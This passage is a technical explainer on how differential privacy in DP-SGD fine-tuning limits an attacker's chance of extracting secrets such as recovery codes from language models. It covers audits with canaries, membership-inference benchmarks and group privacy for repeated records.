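With a million samples, the error in locating the cut-off is below 0.002 and the error in the average is below 0.01, each with probability 0.999. That is accurate enough when the attacker chooses among ten candidates. For the six-digit code, the simulation would keep only one of the million samples, and an error of 0.01 would be 10,000 times the baseline. A numerical accountant works better here. It computes δ as a function of ε, and the exact cap is the smallest value of δ(ε) + e^ε·κ over all ε.

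The same paper compares this cap with one based on mutual information, the average number of bits that the output reveals about the record. For a single unsampled step at σ = 1 with 100 equally likely candidates, an earlier bound by Guo and colleagues caps the attacker's success rate at about 35%, and the blow-up function caps it at about 9%. Averages of information are poorly suited to rare secrets because they do not distinguish a small leak in every run from a complete leak in a few.

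Limits on expected reconstruction error suit other kinds of harm better, such as the recovery of a blurred but recognisable face. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, derive a lower limit on the expected error of any reconstruction by combining the uncertainty in the data with the information that DP-SGD reveals, computed from its sampling rates and noise multipliers. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) has a related result, that accurate reconstruction is impossible if the privacy loss is small compared with the number of dimensions in a highly uncertain record. But five correct digits out of six do not open a customer's account, so Bourne and Allison recommend threshold guarantees, like the cap above, for secrets that matter only when recovered almost exactly.

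### The same ε with different caps

Two runs with the same ε and δ can have quite different caps. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle trained for 100 steps on images of handwritten digits at sampling rates from 0.01 to 0.99, adjusting σ at each rate to keep the guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The attacker had ten equally likely candidates for the missing image, so a blind guess succeeded 10% of the time.

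| Sampling rate q | Cap on success | Success of their best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 0.20 | about 0.15 |
| 0.99 | about 0.35 | about 0.32 |

An attack that scores each candidate against the noisy gradients shows that the difference does not come from loose mathematics. In this setting, a much smaller sampling rate roughly halves the attacker's success without increasing ε.

The lopsided privacy loss of sampled training explains most of this. At q = 0.01, an image has a 37% chance of entering none of the 100 batches, in which case the attacker learns nothing about it. The run also needs less noise, so the image is more exposed when it does enter. The occasional large loss uses up most of the δ and determines ε, but it adds little to an attacker's average success at choosing among ten candidates. At q = 0.99, the image is in nearly every batch and leaks a moderate amount in almost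 every run.

The advantage of a small sampling rate may not carry over to secrets that are hard to guess. An attacker guessing a six-digit code depends on rare, large privacy losses, and the experiment set the two runs to match there. For such a code, ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001 alone cap the attacker's chance of success at 65 in a million or less in both runs, and the exact caps are probably close. At a fixed ε, small sampling rates therefore help most against attackers who already have a short list of candidates.

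### The example run

For 100,000 tickets with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps, the Gaussian approximation gives μ ≈ 0.41. The cap for a six-digit code is then Φ(−4.75 + 0.41) = Φ(−4.34), or about seven in a million. The table compares this with the cap from the accountant's ε of 2.1 at δ = 0.000001. The last column is for an attacker who sees every update and knows which ten batches contained the ticket, which gives μ = 3.16.

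| Secret | Blind guess | Gaussian approximation | From ε = 2.1 and δ | Batch membership known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 1 in a million | 7.2 in a million | 9.2 in a million | 5.6% |
| Four-digit code | 1 in 10,000 | 4.8 in 10,000 | 8.2 in 10,000 | 29% |
| One of ten options | 10% | 19% | 82% | 97% |

The third column contains approximations. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) describes the Gaussian formula as accurate for the tens of thousands of steps common in private deep learning, but the example run has only 1,000. Because the formula understates the far tail, the true cap for the six-digit code is probably somewhat above 7.2 in a million. The fourth column is a valid upper bound as long as the accountant's ε is also a valid upper bound. For the code, the two columns are so close that it hardly matters which one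 is used.

The fourth column is nearly useless for the one-in-ten guess. A single (ε, δ) pair gives one straight line above the curve 1 − f, and the line for δ = 0.000001 touches the curve only near very small κ. Other pairs are equally valid for the same run, and one of them, roughly ε = 0.45 with δ = 0.037, gives a cap of 19% at κ = 0.1. That is the best bound for this attacker, although nobody would publish a δ of 0.037 as a privacy guarantee.

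The last column shows that the secrecy of the batches lowers the cap on the code from 5.6% to a few in a million.

More guesses raise κ and therefore the cap. An attacker who can test 1,000 candidates for a six-digit code on a login page has κ = 0.001, and the Gaussian approximation gives a cap of about 0.37%.

The cap also limits the expected number of secrets an attacker extracts, because expected counts add even when the events are related. Suppose each of the 100,000 tickets contains its own random six-digit code and the attacker makes one guess per ticket. The expected number of correct guesses is at most about 0.7, compared with 0.1 without the model. With four-digit codes, the limit is about 48, compared with 10 from blind guessing. A tiny risk to each customer can therefore make it likely that at least a few codes leak.

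Expected counts leave open the chance of an unusually bad outcome. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a bound on the whole distribution. For an ε-DP procedure with δ = 0, the number of leaked secrets is no worse than the number of heads in a series of independent coin flips, one for each secret. The coin for a guess with prior probability p comes up heads with probability

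e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

With ε = 2.1 and 100,000 six-digit codes, five or more leaks would then have a probability below 0.2%. This bound assumes that the secrets are independent and that neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, so an ε defined by adding or removing a record does not transfer directly. When δ is above zero, the bound gains an extra term of roughly the number of secrets times δ. For 100,000 secrets and δ = 0.000001, this term is 10%, far larger than the 0.2%. Protecting a large set of secrets at once therefore requires a much smaller δ.

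### How unpredictable must a secret be?

Che and colleagues turn the cap into a rule about the secret. Min-entropy, written H∞, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the likeliest value. A uniform six-digit code has 19.93 bits, and a code from a skewed distribution has fewer. If the attacker may submit m guesses and the company accepts a success probability of at most τ, then under ε-DP with δ = 0 it is enough that

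H∞ ≥ ε·log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ).

The rule follows from the cap. The m most likely values have a total probability of at most m·2^(−H∞), so κ is no larger than that. Requiring e^ε·κ ≤ τ and taking logarithms gives the inequality. For a run with positive δ, τ − δ replaces τ.

With ε = 2.1 and a target risk of one in 1,000, a code needs 13.0 bits of entropy to withstand one guess. A random four-digit code, with 13.29 bits, just passes. Withstanding a thousand guesses takes 23.0 bits, so the six-digit code fails and an eight-digit code, with 26.6 bits, passes. Each additional unit of ε raises the requirement by 1.44 bits, and each additional random digit adds 3.32 bits to the code. A company that controls the format of its codes may find it easier to use longer ones than to add noise to the training.

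The rule is tight for a uniform prior and a target risk of at most one half, meaning that no lower threshold would be safe for every ε-DP procedure. Che and colleagues prove this by constructing a procedure that reaches the cap. With ten equally likely secrets and ε = 1, it releases the true secret with probability of about 0.19 and otherwise releases one of the ten at random. The released value is correct with probability e × 0.1, or about 27.2%, and adding or removing the secret changes no outcome's probability by more than a factor of e.

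Only attacks on fine-tuned models can show whether DP-SGD ever leaks as much as the construction does. For skewed priors, the rule still guarantees safety but can require more entropy than necessary, because the m most likely values may have a total probability well below m times the probability of the most likely one. The exact threshold is also unknown when neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record.

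### Does differential privacy bound extraction at all?

Liu and colleagues argue that it does not, and their paper gives a theorem to that effect. They compare two upper bounds for an ε-DP procedure. An attacker's advantage at telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). The probability of extracting a text with prior probability p₀ can be as high as e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀). The second expression is larger whenever

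p₀ > (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1).

The threshold is 0.24 at ε = 1 and approaches one third as ε grows. So for text with a prior above one third, a guarantee can look strong as a limit on telling datasets apart and still allow a high probability of extraction at any ε.

Comparing two upper bounds gives only weak evidence, since a real procedure might reach neither, but an example confirms the conclusion directly. Suppose the company discards its tickets and releases a program that always answers "Thank you for contacting us." The program has ε = 0, yet it reproduces that sentence from every ticket that contains it. This is consistent with differential privacy because the answer reveals nothing about any ticket.

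Che and colleagues reply that every such case requires guessable text. If an ε-DP procedure leaks a secret with probability above τ, where τ is at most one half, the cap implies that κ is above e^(−ε)·τ. At ε = 2.1, the probability of extraction can exceed 1% only if the attacker already had more than about a 1 in 800 chance of guessing the text. For the recovery code, the condition in Liu and colleagues' theorem holds only if ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The two results are compatible, but the cap is the relevant one for a random secret that occurs once.

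The objection still holds in two situations. The first is a model that recites a famous book, because differential privacy limits only the influence of each copy. The second is ordinary prose, where nobody knows κ. Liu and colleagues note that the prior of natural language is hard to estimate, and a cap equal to 8 times an unknown number is also unknown. They instead propose a direct measure, which requires that an attacker need at least 2^b expected queries to make the model emit any protected passage of a given length. This measure applies to guessable text, but it has to be estimated for each finished model and gives no guarantee before training.

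### What the average hides

The cap limits the attacker's average success over secrets drawn from the attacker's prior, so an individual customer's risk can exceed 1 − f(κ). Suppose customers choose their own four-digit codes, and 2% choose 1234. Then κ = 0.02, and the Gaussian approximation for the example run gives a cap of about 5%. An attacker who always tries 1234 succeeds every time against those 2%, without using the model, yet the average success rate is 2%, which is within the cap.

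Step 2 of the proof gives a bound for a single customer, s_z ≤ 1 − f(a_z), where a_z is the chance that the attack would have named that customer's code if their ticket had been left out. A customer with an unusual code is well protected against an attacker who tries popular codes first, but not against one who has a personal reason to try the unusual one.

Swanberg and colleagues measured how much the prior matters. They calculated the largest ε that keeps an attacker's normalised gain, (success − prior)/(1 − prior), at or below 0.05 for the most exposed secret, with δ = 0.00001:

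| Type of secret | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an e-mail, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | 0.25 |

People choose 123456789 as a password far more often than chance would suggest, and an ε that easily hides a random number gives its owner little protection. At ε = 1, the bound on the gain is 0.24 for the most popular password and far below 0.05 for the median one. The exact figures are less reliable than the ordering because they depend on modelling choices. Swanberg and colleagues assumed that password popularity follows Zipf's law, in which a few values account for much of the total, and used an untuned GPT-2 model to estimate how predictable the names were. A company that tests its model only with random canaries will underestimate the danger to predictable secrets.

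The average also covers the randomness of training, so seven in a million is the probability before the model is trained. Once the noise has been drawn, a particular model may be one of the rare ones that reveal the code, and we can't tell from the cap whether it is. Balle and colleagues point out that methods such as DP-SGD cannot provide a guarantee that covers every possible output, because their privacy loss has no upper limit.

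### Attackers who know less

A bound on the fully informed attacker also covers a stranger at the chat window who does not know the other 99,999 tickets. *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a version of this bound for an attacker who sees only the output of training and knows only the distribution of the records. It has the same form, but its baseline depends on what this weaker attacker could guess.

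The baseline can be much lower for an attacker who knows less. If two relatives write to the company and the second ticket mentions most of the code in the first, κ is high for someone who has read the second ticket and low for everyone else. A company worried only about strangers could use the lower value if it is sure they cannot obtain the second ticket. That assumption is risky because the finished model may itself leak the ticket.

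The cap depends on the attacker's goal as well as their knowledge. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data and wants to match any record in it. The cap then grows by a factor of n, the number of records, to n·e^ε·κ. The paper considers this factor unavoidable, because one guess has n chances to match. Blind guessing also becomes more successful. If each record has probability 1/n of taking some value, an attacker who guesses that value matches at least one record about 63% of the time for large n, even if the model releases nothing. With 100,000 tickets that have random six-digit codes, one blind guess matches some ticket about 9.5% of the time. A claim that an attack "recovered a real record" is uninformative without this baseline. If success means matching one ticket chosen at random, the factor of n disappears.

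A better cap would be most useful for an observer who sees only the finished model, but this is also the hardest case in which to obtain one. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle note that in some settings simple enough to analyse, the final model has a stronger guarantee than the full sequence of gradients. No comparable theorem covers the fine-tuning of a large language model, so the company has to use the cap for an observer who sees every update.

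## How close do attacks on fine-tuned models come to the cap?

An attacker who sees every noisy update and has a short list of candidates for the secret can come very close to the extraction cap. Attackers who see only the finished language model have so far fallen far short of it, partly because the finished model reveals limited information and perhaps partly because researchers haven't yet tried strong enough attacks.

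### Reading the secret from the updates

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle built an attack to test their own cap. The attacker has all the noisy gradient sums, and therefore the weights at every step, along with every training record except one. The attacker also has a list of equally likely candidates for the missing record. With the company's tickets, each candidate would be the same ticket with a different recovery code. The attack works as follows:

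1. At each training step, subtract the clipped gradients of the known records from the noisy sum. What remains is the missing record's clipped gradient plus noise.
2. For each candidate, compute the clipped gradient it would have produced at that step's weights.
3. Take the inner product of this gradient with the remainder, which measures how far the remainder points in the candidate's direction.
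4. Add up each candidate's inner products over all steps and guess the candidate with the largest total.

If every clipped gradient has length C, the true candidate's inner product at each step has mean C² and standard deviation σC². A wrong candidate's inner product has the same standard deviation but a lower mean, which is close to zero if its gradient is at right angles to the true one. Over T steps, the gap between the two totals grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only with √T.

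This version assumes that the record is in every batch. Under sampling, most steps contain only noise, and summing them all hides the signal from the few that include the record. The improved attack therefore keeps only the qT largest inner products for each candidate, because the record entered about qT batches. At q = 0.02, this did much better than summing every step and came fairly close to the cap.

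In the example run, qT is 10. Noise alone pushes about ten of the 1,000 inner products more than 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and each step that contains the ticket exceeds that threshold only about 9% of the time, so the attack keeps on average only about one of the ticket's ten steps. The best possible score is the sum of the steps' privacy losses, each computed from that step's inner product. It gives more weight to large values without discarding the rest.

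In the main test, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They used ε = 1, 10 and 100, and gave the attacker ten candidates for the missing image. At all three settings, the attack's success rate was very close to the cap. The classifiers were 61.88%, 89.09% and 91.27% accurate, compared with 93.91% without privacy, so the attack came close to the cap on useful models as well as on one that learned little. Every batch contained every record, so these runs tested the cap without amplification. In the comparison of sampling rates at ε = 4, covered in the previous section, attacks were also not far below their caps.

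### Why a recovery code is harder to read

Ten candidates are far fewer than the million possible six-digit codes. On images of handwritten digits, the gap between the attack and the cap widened as the list of candidates grew and as ε rose. The attack still came fairly close to the cap for ε below 10 and up to 1,024 candidates, about the number of possible three-digit codes. The attack would need one gradient per candidate per step, so a six-digit code would require a billion gradients over the example run.

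The candidates would also be hard to tell apart. Two versions of a ticket that differ only in the code share all their other text, so their gradients point in similar directions. Suppose the cosine between the gradients is 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The signal that separates the candidates, relative to the noise, is then about a third of what it would be at a right angle. The cap doesn't account for this because it is based on the difference between a run that contains the ticket and one that does not, and the whole ticket contributes to that difference. This effect would protect a ticket less if it contained little besides the code.

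Even an attacker who sees every update does much worse without a list of candidates. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle tried such an attack, which adjusts an image until its gradients match the noisy ones. It began to recover handwritten digits at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and CIFAR-10 photographs between 1,000 and 10,000. In an older attack that uses only the final model, the attacker trains many models that differ in one record, then trains a separate network to work out that record from the weights. This reconstructs images from models trained without privacy, but it failed at every reasonable DP setting.

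### How an audit measures leakage

In an audit, the model's owner plants canaries in the training data, holds back similar ones as a control, and tests how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. Suppose the attack flags a share TPR of the planted canaries and a share FPR of the held-back ones. Under (ε, δ)-DP, TPR can be at most e^ε·FPR + δ, so

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

An attack that detects half of the canaries included in training while wrongly flagging 1% of those left out shows that ε is at least about 3.9, before allowing for sampling error. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the true ε as lying between such a lower bound and the accountant's upper bound. Earlier audits of DP-SGD in which the auditor chose the canary's gradients directly produced lower bounds within about 30% of the accountant's figure. The accountant's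 figure is therefore not far above the true ε for the observer it assumes.

Auditors of language models have to work with text, and nobody knows which text produces a near-worst-case gradient. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2, Google's open language model, on the PersonaChat conversation dataset and simply used vocabulary tokens that never occurred in that dataset as canaries. It left better canaries to later work.

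Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argued that earlier audits looked reassuring because their canaries were weak. One of their own designs pairs two tokens that each occur in the data but never next to each other. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned without privacy, their canaries raised the share of canaries detected at a 1% false-positive rate from 4.2% to 49.6%. For a model trained with a guarantee of ε = 4, their audit gave a lower bound on ε of about 1. The audit did not use shadow models (extra models that the attacker trains for comparison), chosen gradients or access to intermediate updates.

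With one guess at the recovery code, an ε of 4 allows a success rate of about 55 in a million and an ε of 1 allows about 2.7 in a million, plus δ in each case. The audit shows only that ε is at least 1, so the company can't rely on the smaller cap.

### Canaries that a model can learn

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of canary affects the result. Its canaries were realistic company e-mails that a language model wrote at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The e-mails were unusual enough to have a detectable effect on the audited model, but close enough to ordinary text for it to learn them. Each audit included 3,000 canaries in the training data and held out another 3,000.

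Their privacy test used Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on the Enron e-mails with each canary included once. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The noise multiplier was only 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004, and the model took 2,700 steps to reach the same loss as training without privacy. If a canary took part in every step, the Gaussian privacy parameter μ would be about 13,000. If it took part in five steps, the expected number, μ would be about 572. Both are far too large to offer any protection.

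The measured leakage was much smaller. The audit estimated μ from the attack's true- and false-positive rates, and only the synthetic e-mails gave values above 1.35, the level at which an attack identifies 75% of members with a 25% false-positive rate. All the older types of canary gave lower values, including Panda and colleagues' token pairs and random strings of tokens. An audit using only those types would have found no cause for concern, even though the model had practically no privacy guarantee.

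The estimate also does not cover the part of the trade-off curve that matters most for a code. For a six-digit code, that part is near a false-positive rate of one in a million, but an audit with 3,000 held-back canaries cannot observe a nonzero rate below one in 3,000. Mitchell and colleagues also ignore thresholds that flag fewer than 30 canaries, because noise dominates there. Converting a measured μ into an extraction rate for the code would require assuming that the curve keeps its Gaussian shape far beyond the data.

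### Strong and weak attackers at the same ε

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of fine-tuning open models with DP, mainly on Pythia 1B. Its attacks rank records by how much more likely they are under the fine-tuned model than under a reference model. The AUC is the probability that a training record ranks above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages over the four methods.

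| Attacker's reference model | Fine-tuning data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the same way on other records | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned the same way on other records | Like the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Public pretrained model | Unlike the pretraining data | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Public pretrained model | Like the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

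At ε = 8, an attacker with only the public model does little better than chance, while one with a matching reference model does much better. Marek and colleagues conclude that ε = 8 leaves a practical risk and recommend values below 0.1. They also conclude that fine-tuning data leaks more when it is similar to the pretraining data. This holds on average, but not for every fine-tuning method. At ε = 8, the strong attack's AUC for prefix tuning, which trains a short learned prefix, rose from 0.63 on unfamiliar data to 0.90 on familiar data, but the AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when only the last layer was trained.

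The strong attacker's AUCs at ε = 0.1 are too high to be explained by leakage from the fine-tuned model alone. Swapping a training record with an unseen one removes one record and adds another, so it can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^0.2, plus a tiny term from δ. The AUC p must then satisfy p ≤ e^0.2·(1 − p), which limits it to about 0.55. The benchmark's averages are 0.61 and 0.64, and some single results reach 0.80.

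The attacker's reference model may account for some of the excess. It was trained on a different split of the same data, and if that split contained the records treated as unseen, the reference model would help separate them from the training records. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that their strong attacker knows the exact data split. Reporting the best of several attack settings would add slightly to the excess, and a mismatch between the training code and its privacy accounting is another possible cause. There is no excess to explain at ε = 8, because that guarantee allows an AUC close to 1.

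Extraction was weaker than membership inference. At ε = 0.1, the canaries' exposure was around 1.44 bits. That is the average for a random ranking of a large set of candidates, so access to the models did not detectably help in finding the canaries.

### When a recovered canary proves nothing

An attacker may guess a canary correctly even if the model leaked nothing. In an audit, Che and colleagues therefore count an extraction rate as contradicting a claimed guarantee only if it exceeds the cap for that canary's baseline guess rate κ. In one of their experiments, an attacker with four guesses recovered a secret 41% of the time from a procedure with ε = 1. The four most likely values already had a combined probability of 35.5%, which put the cap at 76%, so this rate did not contradict the guarantee.

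They tested the condition on Pythia-410m, fine-tuned with DP at ε = 4. For one guess and a target risk of 10%, their rule requires a secret to have at least 9.09 bits of entropy. The canaries were new strings sampled from the base model, so they read like ordinary text. Guessing without the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. No canaries were extracted from the fine-tuned model, above or below the threshold.

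Surprisal, or how unlikely the base model finds the planted string, is easy to measure but can put a canary on the wrong side of the threshold. The rule depends on the most likely string that could have been in that position, and a rare string can follow a prompt whose most likely continuation is very easy to guess. Che and colleagues therefore searched for the most likely continuation of each prompt. Of the 240 canaries in one set, 140 were on the safe side according to surprisal but below the threshold according to the search.

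Random six-digit codes avoid the problem because every code is equally likely. But an extraction test that uses them can reveal only a badly broken guarantee and is too coarse to verify the cap. If none of 39 canaries is extracted, the extraction rate could still be as high as 7.4% at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of at most seven in a million would take more than 400,000 canaries with no successes, about four times as many as the company has tickets.

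Membership tests do not have this entropy floor, and they detect smaller effects. But a loss-based audit that finds no leakage does not rule out extraction, because the loss on a record's own text does not show what the model will output for other prompts.

A small effect under DP is also weak evidence of protection if the effect is small without DP. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m at privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to 16, including some runs with repeated canaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, a canary's presence changed the model's score on it by at most 0.006 in every DP run. At ε = 1 the guarantee allows a change of up to 0.46 for a canary that occurs once, and the limit was low enough for a violation to be visible in only eight of the 28 settings. Without DP, the change for a canary that occurs once was only 0.007, so DP had almost nothing to suppress for those canaries. Repeated canaries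 changed the score much more without DP, so the near-zero changes in their DP runs do show that DP had an effect.

### Counting leaks one document at a time

A few records can leak completely even when the average leakage over many records is low. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) shows this with Pythia models trained without DP on the Pile, a large public text collection. The paper compares the models' membership signals with a blind classifier, which judges a document by its words alone and never queries the model. On a fair split of seen and unseen documents, the blind classifier reached an AUC of 0.646. Adding the model's ability to reproduce the rest of a document as a signal raised the AUC by only 0.009, which is consistent with zero.

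Maricato tested extraction on 500 training documents that contained a real e-mail address or telephone number. He prompted Pythia-6.9B 32 times with the text just before each address or number and checked whether any reply contained it exactly. He counted a document as leaked only if an unrelated prompt did not produce the same string. By this test, 83 documents (16.6%) leaked. The rate was 21.3% for e-mail addresses and 9.5% for telephone numbers. Maricato concludes that audits should report extraction for each document instead of one average membership score.

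The argument is sound, though his control probably counts some guessable strings as leaks. Testing an unrelated prompt identifies strings that the model produces everywhere, but not an address that anyone could work out from a name and a company in the surrounding text. Differential privacy compares the model with one trained without the document. Mitchell and colleagues approximate this comparison by counting how many more planted canaries than held-back ones the model completes correctly.

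A per-document count can also be compared with the cap. Suppose the company prompted its model 32 times for each of 500 tickets containing random six-digit codes. At ε = 2.1 and δ = 0.000001, the expected number of recovered codes is at most about 0.13. The chance of recovering 83 or more is below 0.2%, even if the leaks are not independent. A result like Maricato's would therefore be strong evidence that the company's guarantee was false.

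### What a defender can rely on

The company can hide the intermediate updates. Modi and colleagues point out that a trainer who computes all the gradients and publishes no checkpoints rules out attacks that need either. Estimating how much this lowers the cap is much harder. *The Last Iterate Advantage* proposes an estimate that assumes the loss is linear in the weights, so that gradients do not depend on earlier steps. An observer of the final model would then learn only the sum of all the updates, and would have to tell noise with standard deviation σ√T from the same noise shifted by the number of batches that contained the ticket.

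In the example run, the shift is about 10 and the noise is 31.6, which gives μ of about 0.32 instead of 0.41. The cap on the six-digit code falls only from about seven in a million to about five in a million. The estimated gain is larger with weaker noise. At σ = 0.5, μ would fall by a factor of about 3.7. The estimate agreed well with the audits on Gemma 2, but the paper also constructs cases in which it is too low. Modi and colleagues cite nearly tight audits of runs that released only the final model. The company can rely on strangers not seeing the updates, but that doesn't justify subtracting a fixed amount from ε.

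Restricting access further does help. Mitchell and colleagues generated 100,000 e-mails from a model fine-tuned without DP, trained a second model on them, and attacked the second model. Detection was much weaker than with direct access to the first model, though the attack still recovered some canary text. An attacker learns less from a chat window than from the weights, but no theorem gives a smaller cap for chat-only access.

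Ordinary records also produce weaker signals than the worst case in the theory, where a gradient of full length C shifts the sum in a fixed direction. A real ticket's gradient may be shorter, and its direction changes as the model learns. DP-SGD also has difficulty learning unusual records, a problem Zhang and colleagues analysed, and this probably explains part of the low extraction rates in DP models. But the company doesn't choose what its customers write, and it can't easily tell which tickets are close to the worst case. In Mitchell and colleagues' tests, fairly natural e-mails often produced a stronger signal than random tokens, so the strangest-looking ticket may not be the most exposed.

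A defender can't rely on an attack's poor results. Panda and colleagues detected about twelve times as many canaries as the earlier method did, just by designing better canaries, and Marek and colleagues' AUC at ε = 8 rose from 0.51 to 0.73 with a better reference model. Modi and colleagues call the measured lower bound a "moving target" because any new attack can raise it. An audit is still a useful check on the company's software. If the lower bound were reliably above 2.1, the training code or the accounting would have to be wrong.

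## What happens to the cap when an example is repeated?

The cap of about seven in a million applies when the recovery code appears in only one ticket. But customers who get no answer write again, and support staff quote the code in their replies. In the example run, the cap rises to about 45 in a million if two tickets contain the code and to about 0.5% if five do. With ten tickets, the cap is in the tens of percent, which gives almost no protection for a six-digit code.

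### The generic conversion

Any guarantee for one record implies a weaker guarantee for k records, known as group privacy. Let P₀ be the probability that an attack extracts the code when none of the k tickets is in the data, P₁ the probability when one of them is, and so on up to P_k. Each dataset in this chain differs from the next by one ticket, so the ordinary guarantee applies at every link:

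P_j ≤ e^ε·P_(j−1) + δ.

Combining the k inequalities gives

P_k ≤ e^(kε)·P₀ + δ·(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The last run in the chain has no copy of the code in its data, so the baseline guess rate is again one in a million. The one-ticket guarantee doesn't provide this baseline, because an attacker who knows all the other tickets already knows any code repeated in them.

Both terms of the cap grow exponentially with the number of copies, k. The example run has ε = 2.1 and δ = 0.000001. With two copies, the group guarantee has ε = 4.2 and δ = 9.2 in a million, and the cap is 76 in a million. With five copies, δ alone is 0.5% and the cap is 4.1%. With seven, the first term exceeds 1, so the cap no longer limits the probability.

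The conversion also causes numerical trouble. To reach a group δ of 10⁻⁶, the accountant has to compute the one-record ε at a far smaller δ, where ordinary computer arithmetic is unreliable. When Ganesh (2024) tried this in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* for 2,000 steps with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, the TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

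### Counting the copies in each batch

The generic conversion ignores how rarely copies appear in the same batch. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* that if each copy enters batches independently, the number of copies in one batch follows a binomial distribution with mean qk. With ten copies and q = 0.01, about 90.4% of batches contain no copy, 9.1% contain one and 0.4% contain two. Over 1,000 steps, about four batches contain two copies on average, and the chance that at least one batch contains three or more is roughly 11%.

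Ganesh builds exact accounting on this count. Identical tickets have identical clipped gradients at the same weights, so j copies in a batch shift the noisy sum by jC. In units of C, the observer of one step has to choose between two distributions:

- no copies in the data: N(0, σ²)
- k copies in the data: N(J, σ²), where J follows Binomial(k, q)

The second distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, with one component for each possible number of copies. The accountant then adds up the losses over T steps as it does for a single record. Google's open-source accounting library supports this calculation. The result is tight for an observer who sees every update, because a simple one-dimensional training problem reaches it exactly.

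*Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version that also covers groups in which some records join the data and others leave. For groups of 16 with σ = 5, q = 0.001, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the generic conversion allows fewer than 100 training steps, while the joint analysis allows more than 1,000. The two methods nearly agree for a single step with that much noise, but the small difference accumulates over many steps.

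Jiang and colleagues offer a closed formula for the Rényi cost of one step with k copies:

D_α ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ over j from 0 to k of C(k, j)·(1 − q)^(k−j)·q^j·exp(α(α − 1)j²/(2σ²)).

The formula works well for runs whose noise already grows in proportion to k, where they prove that it is close to optimal. But it is far too loose for the example run, where one copy at order 2 gives a privacy loss of 17 over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.17 from the exact moments. The formula averages over the possible values of j in a way that loses the cancellation described earlier, so the loss it gives grows with q instead of q². The full mixture is therefore a better choice for a company with σ = 1.

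### The cap for two, five and ten copies

The Gaussian approximation extends to repeated records. Let r_j(z) = exp((2jz − j²)/(2σ²)) be the density ratio when exactly j copies are in the batch. The average of r_j·r_j′ under N(0, σ²) is exp(jj′/σ²). The variance of the one-step ratio is therefore E[exp(JJ′/σ²)] − 1, where J and J′ are independent draws from Binomial(k, q), and over T steps

μ = √(T·(E[exp(JJ′/σ²)] − 1)).

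With one copy, this reduces to the earlier formula. With a few copies, most of the sum comes from the case J = J′ = 1, which has probability close to (kq)², so μ grows almost in proportion to k. For a six-digit code and one guess, the cap is Φ(−4.75 + μ). Each extra copy adds about 0.42 to μ, which multiplies the cap several times over because −4.75 is so far out in the tail.

| Tickets containing the code | μ | Cap, Gaussian approximation | Cap, generic conversion |
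|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 7.2 in a million | 9.2 in a million |
| 2 | 0.84 | 45 in a million | 76 in a million |
| 5 | 2.15 | 0.47% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 4.6 | 44% | none |

The third column is an approximation, and its entry for ten copies needs the most caution. Taken literally, the formula gives a μ of more than 1,000 for that entry, because the exponential gives enormous weight to batches with seven or more copies. The chance of even one such batch in the whole run is about one in a billion. The table leaves out batches with six or more copies, which can change the true cap by at most about two in ten million.

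Even after that correction, 44% is too high, because the squared ratio overstates the typical loss when the loss per step is this large. Computing the mean, spread and skew of the loss directly from the mixture gives a cap of about 24% for ten copies. The same calculation gives about 0.5% for five copies, which agrees with the table. A quarter is a reasonable estimate for ten copies, but the company would need a full numerical accountant for any figure it publishes.

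Published accounting shows the same pattern. In Ganesh's run, which has the same q and σ as the example and twice as many steps, ε at k copies stays close to k times its one-record value, even when it reaches about 50. For the example run, the Gaussian formula gives an ε of about 12 at five copies, while five times the one-copy value is 9.2. Because the cap depends on e^ε, it rises very fast even when ε grows almost linearly.

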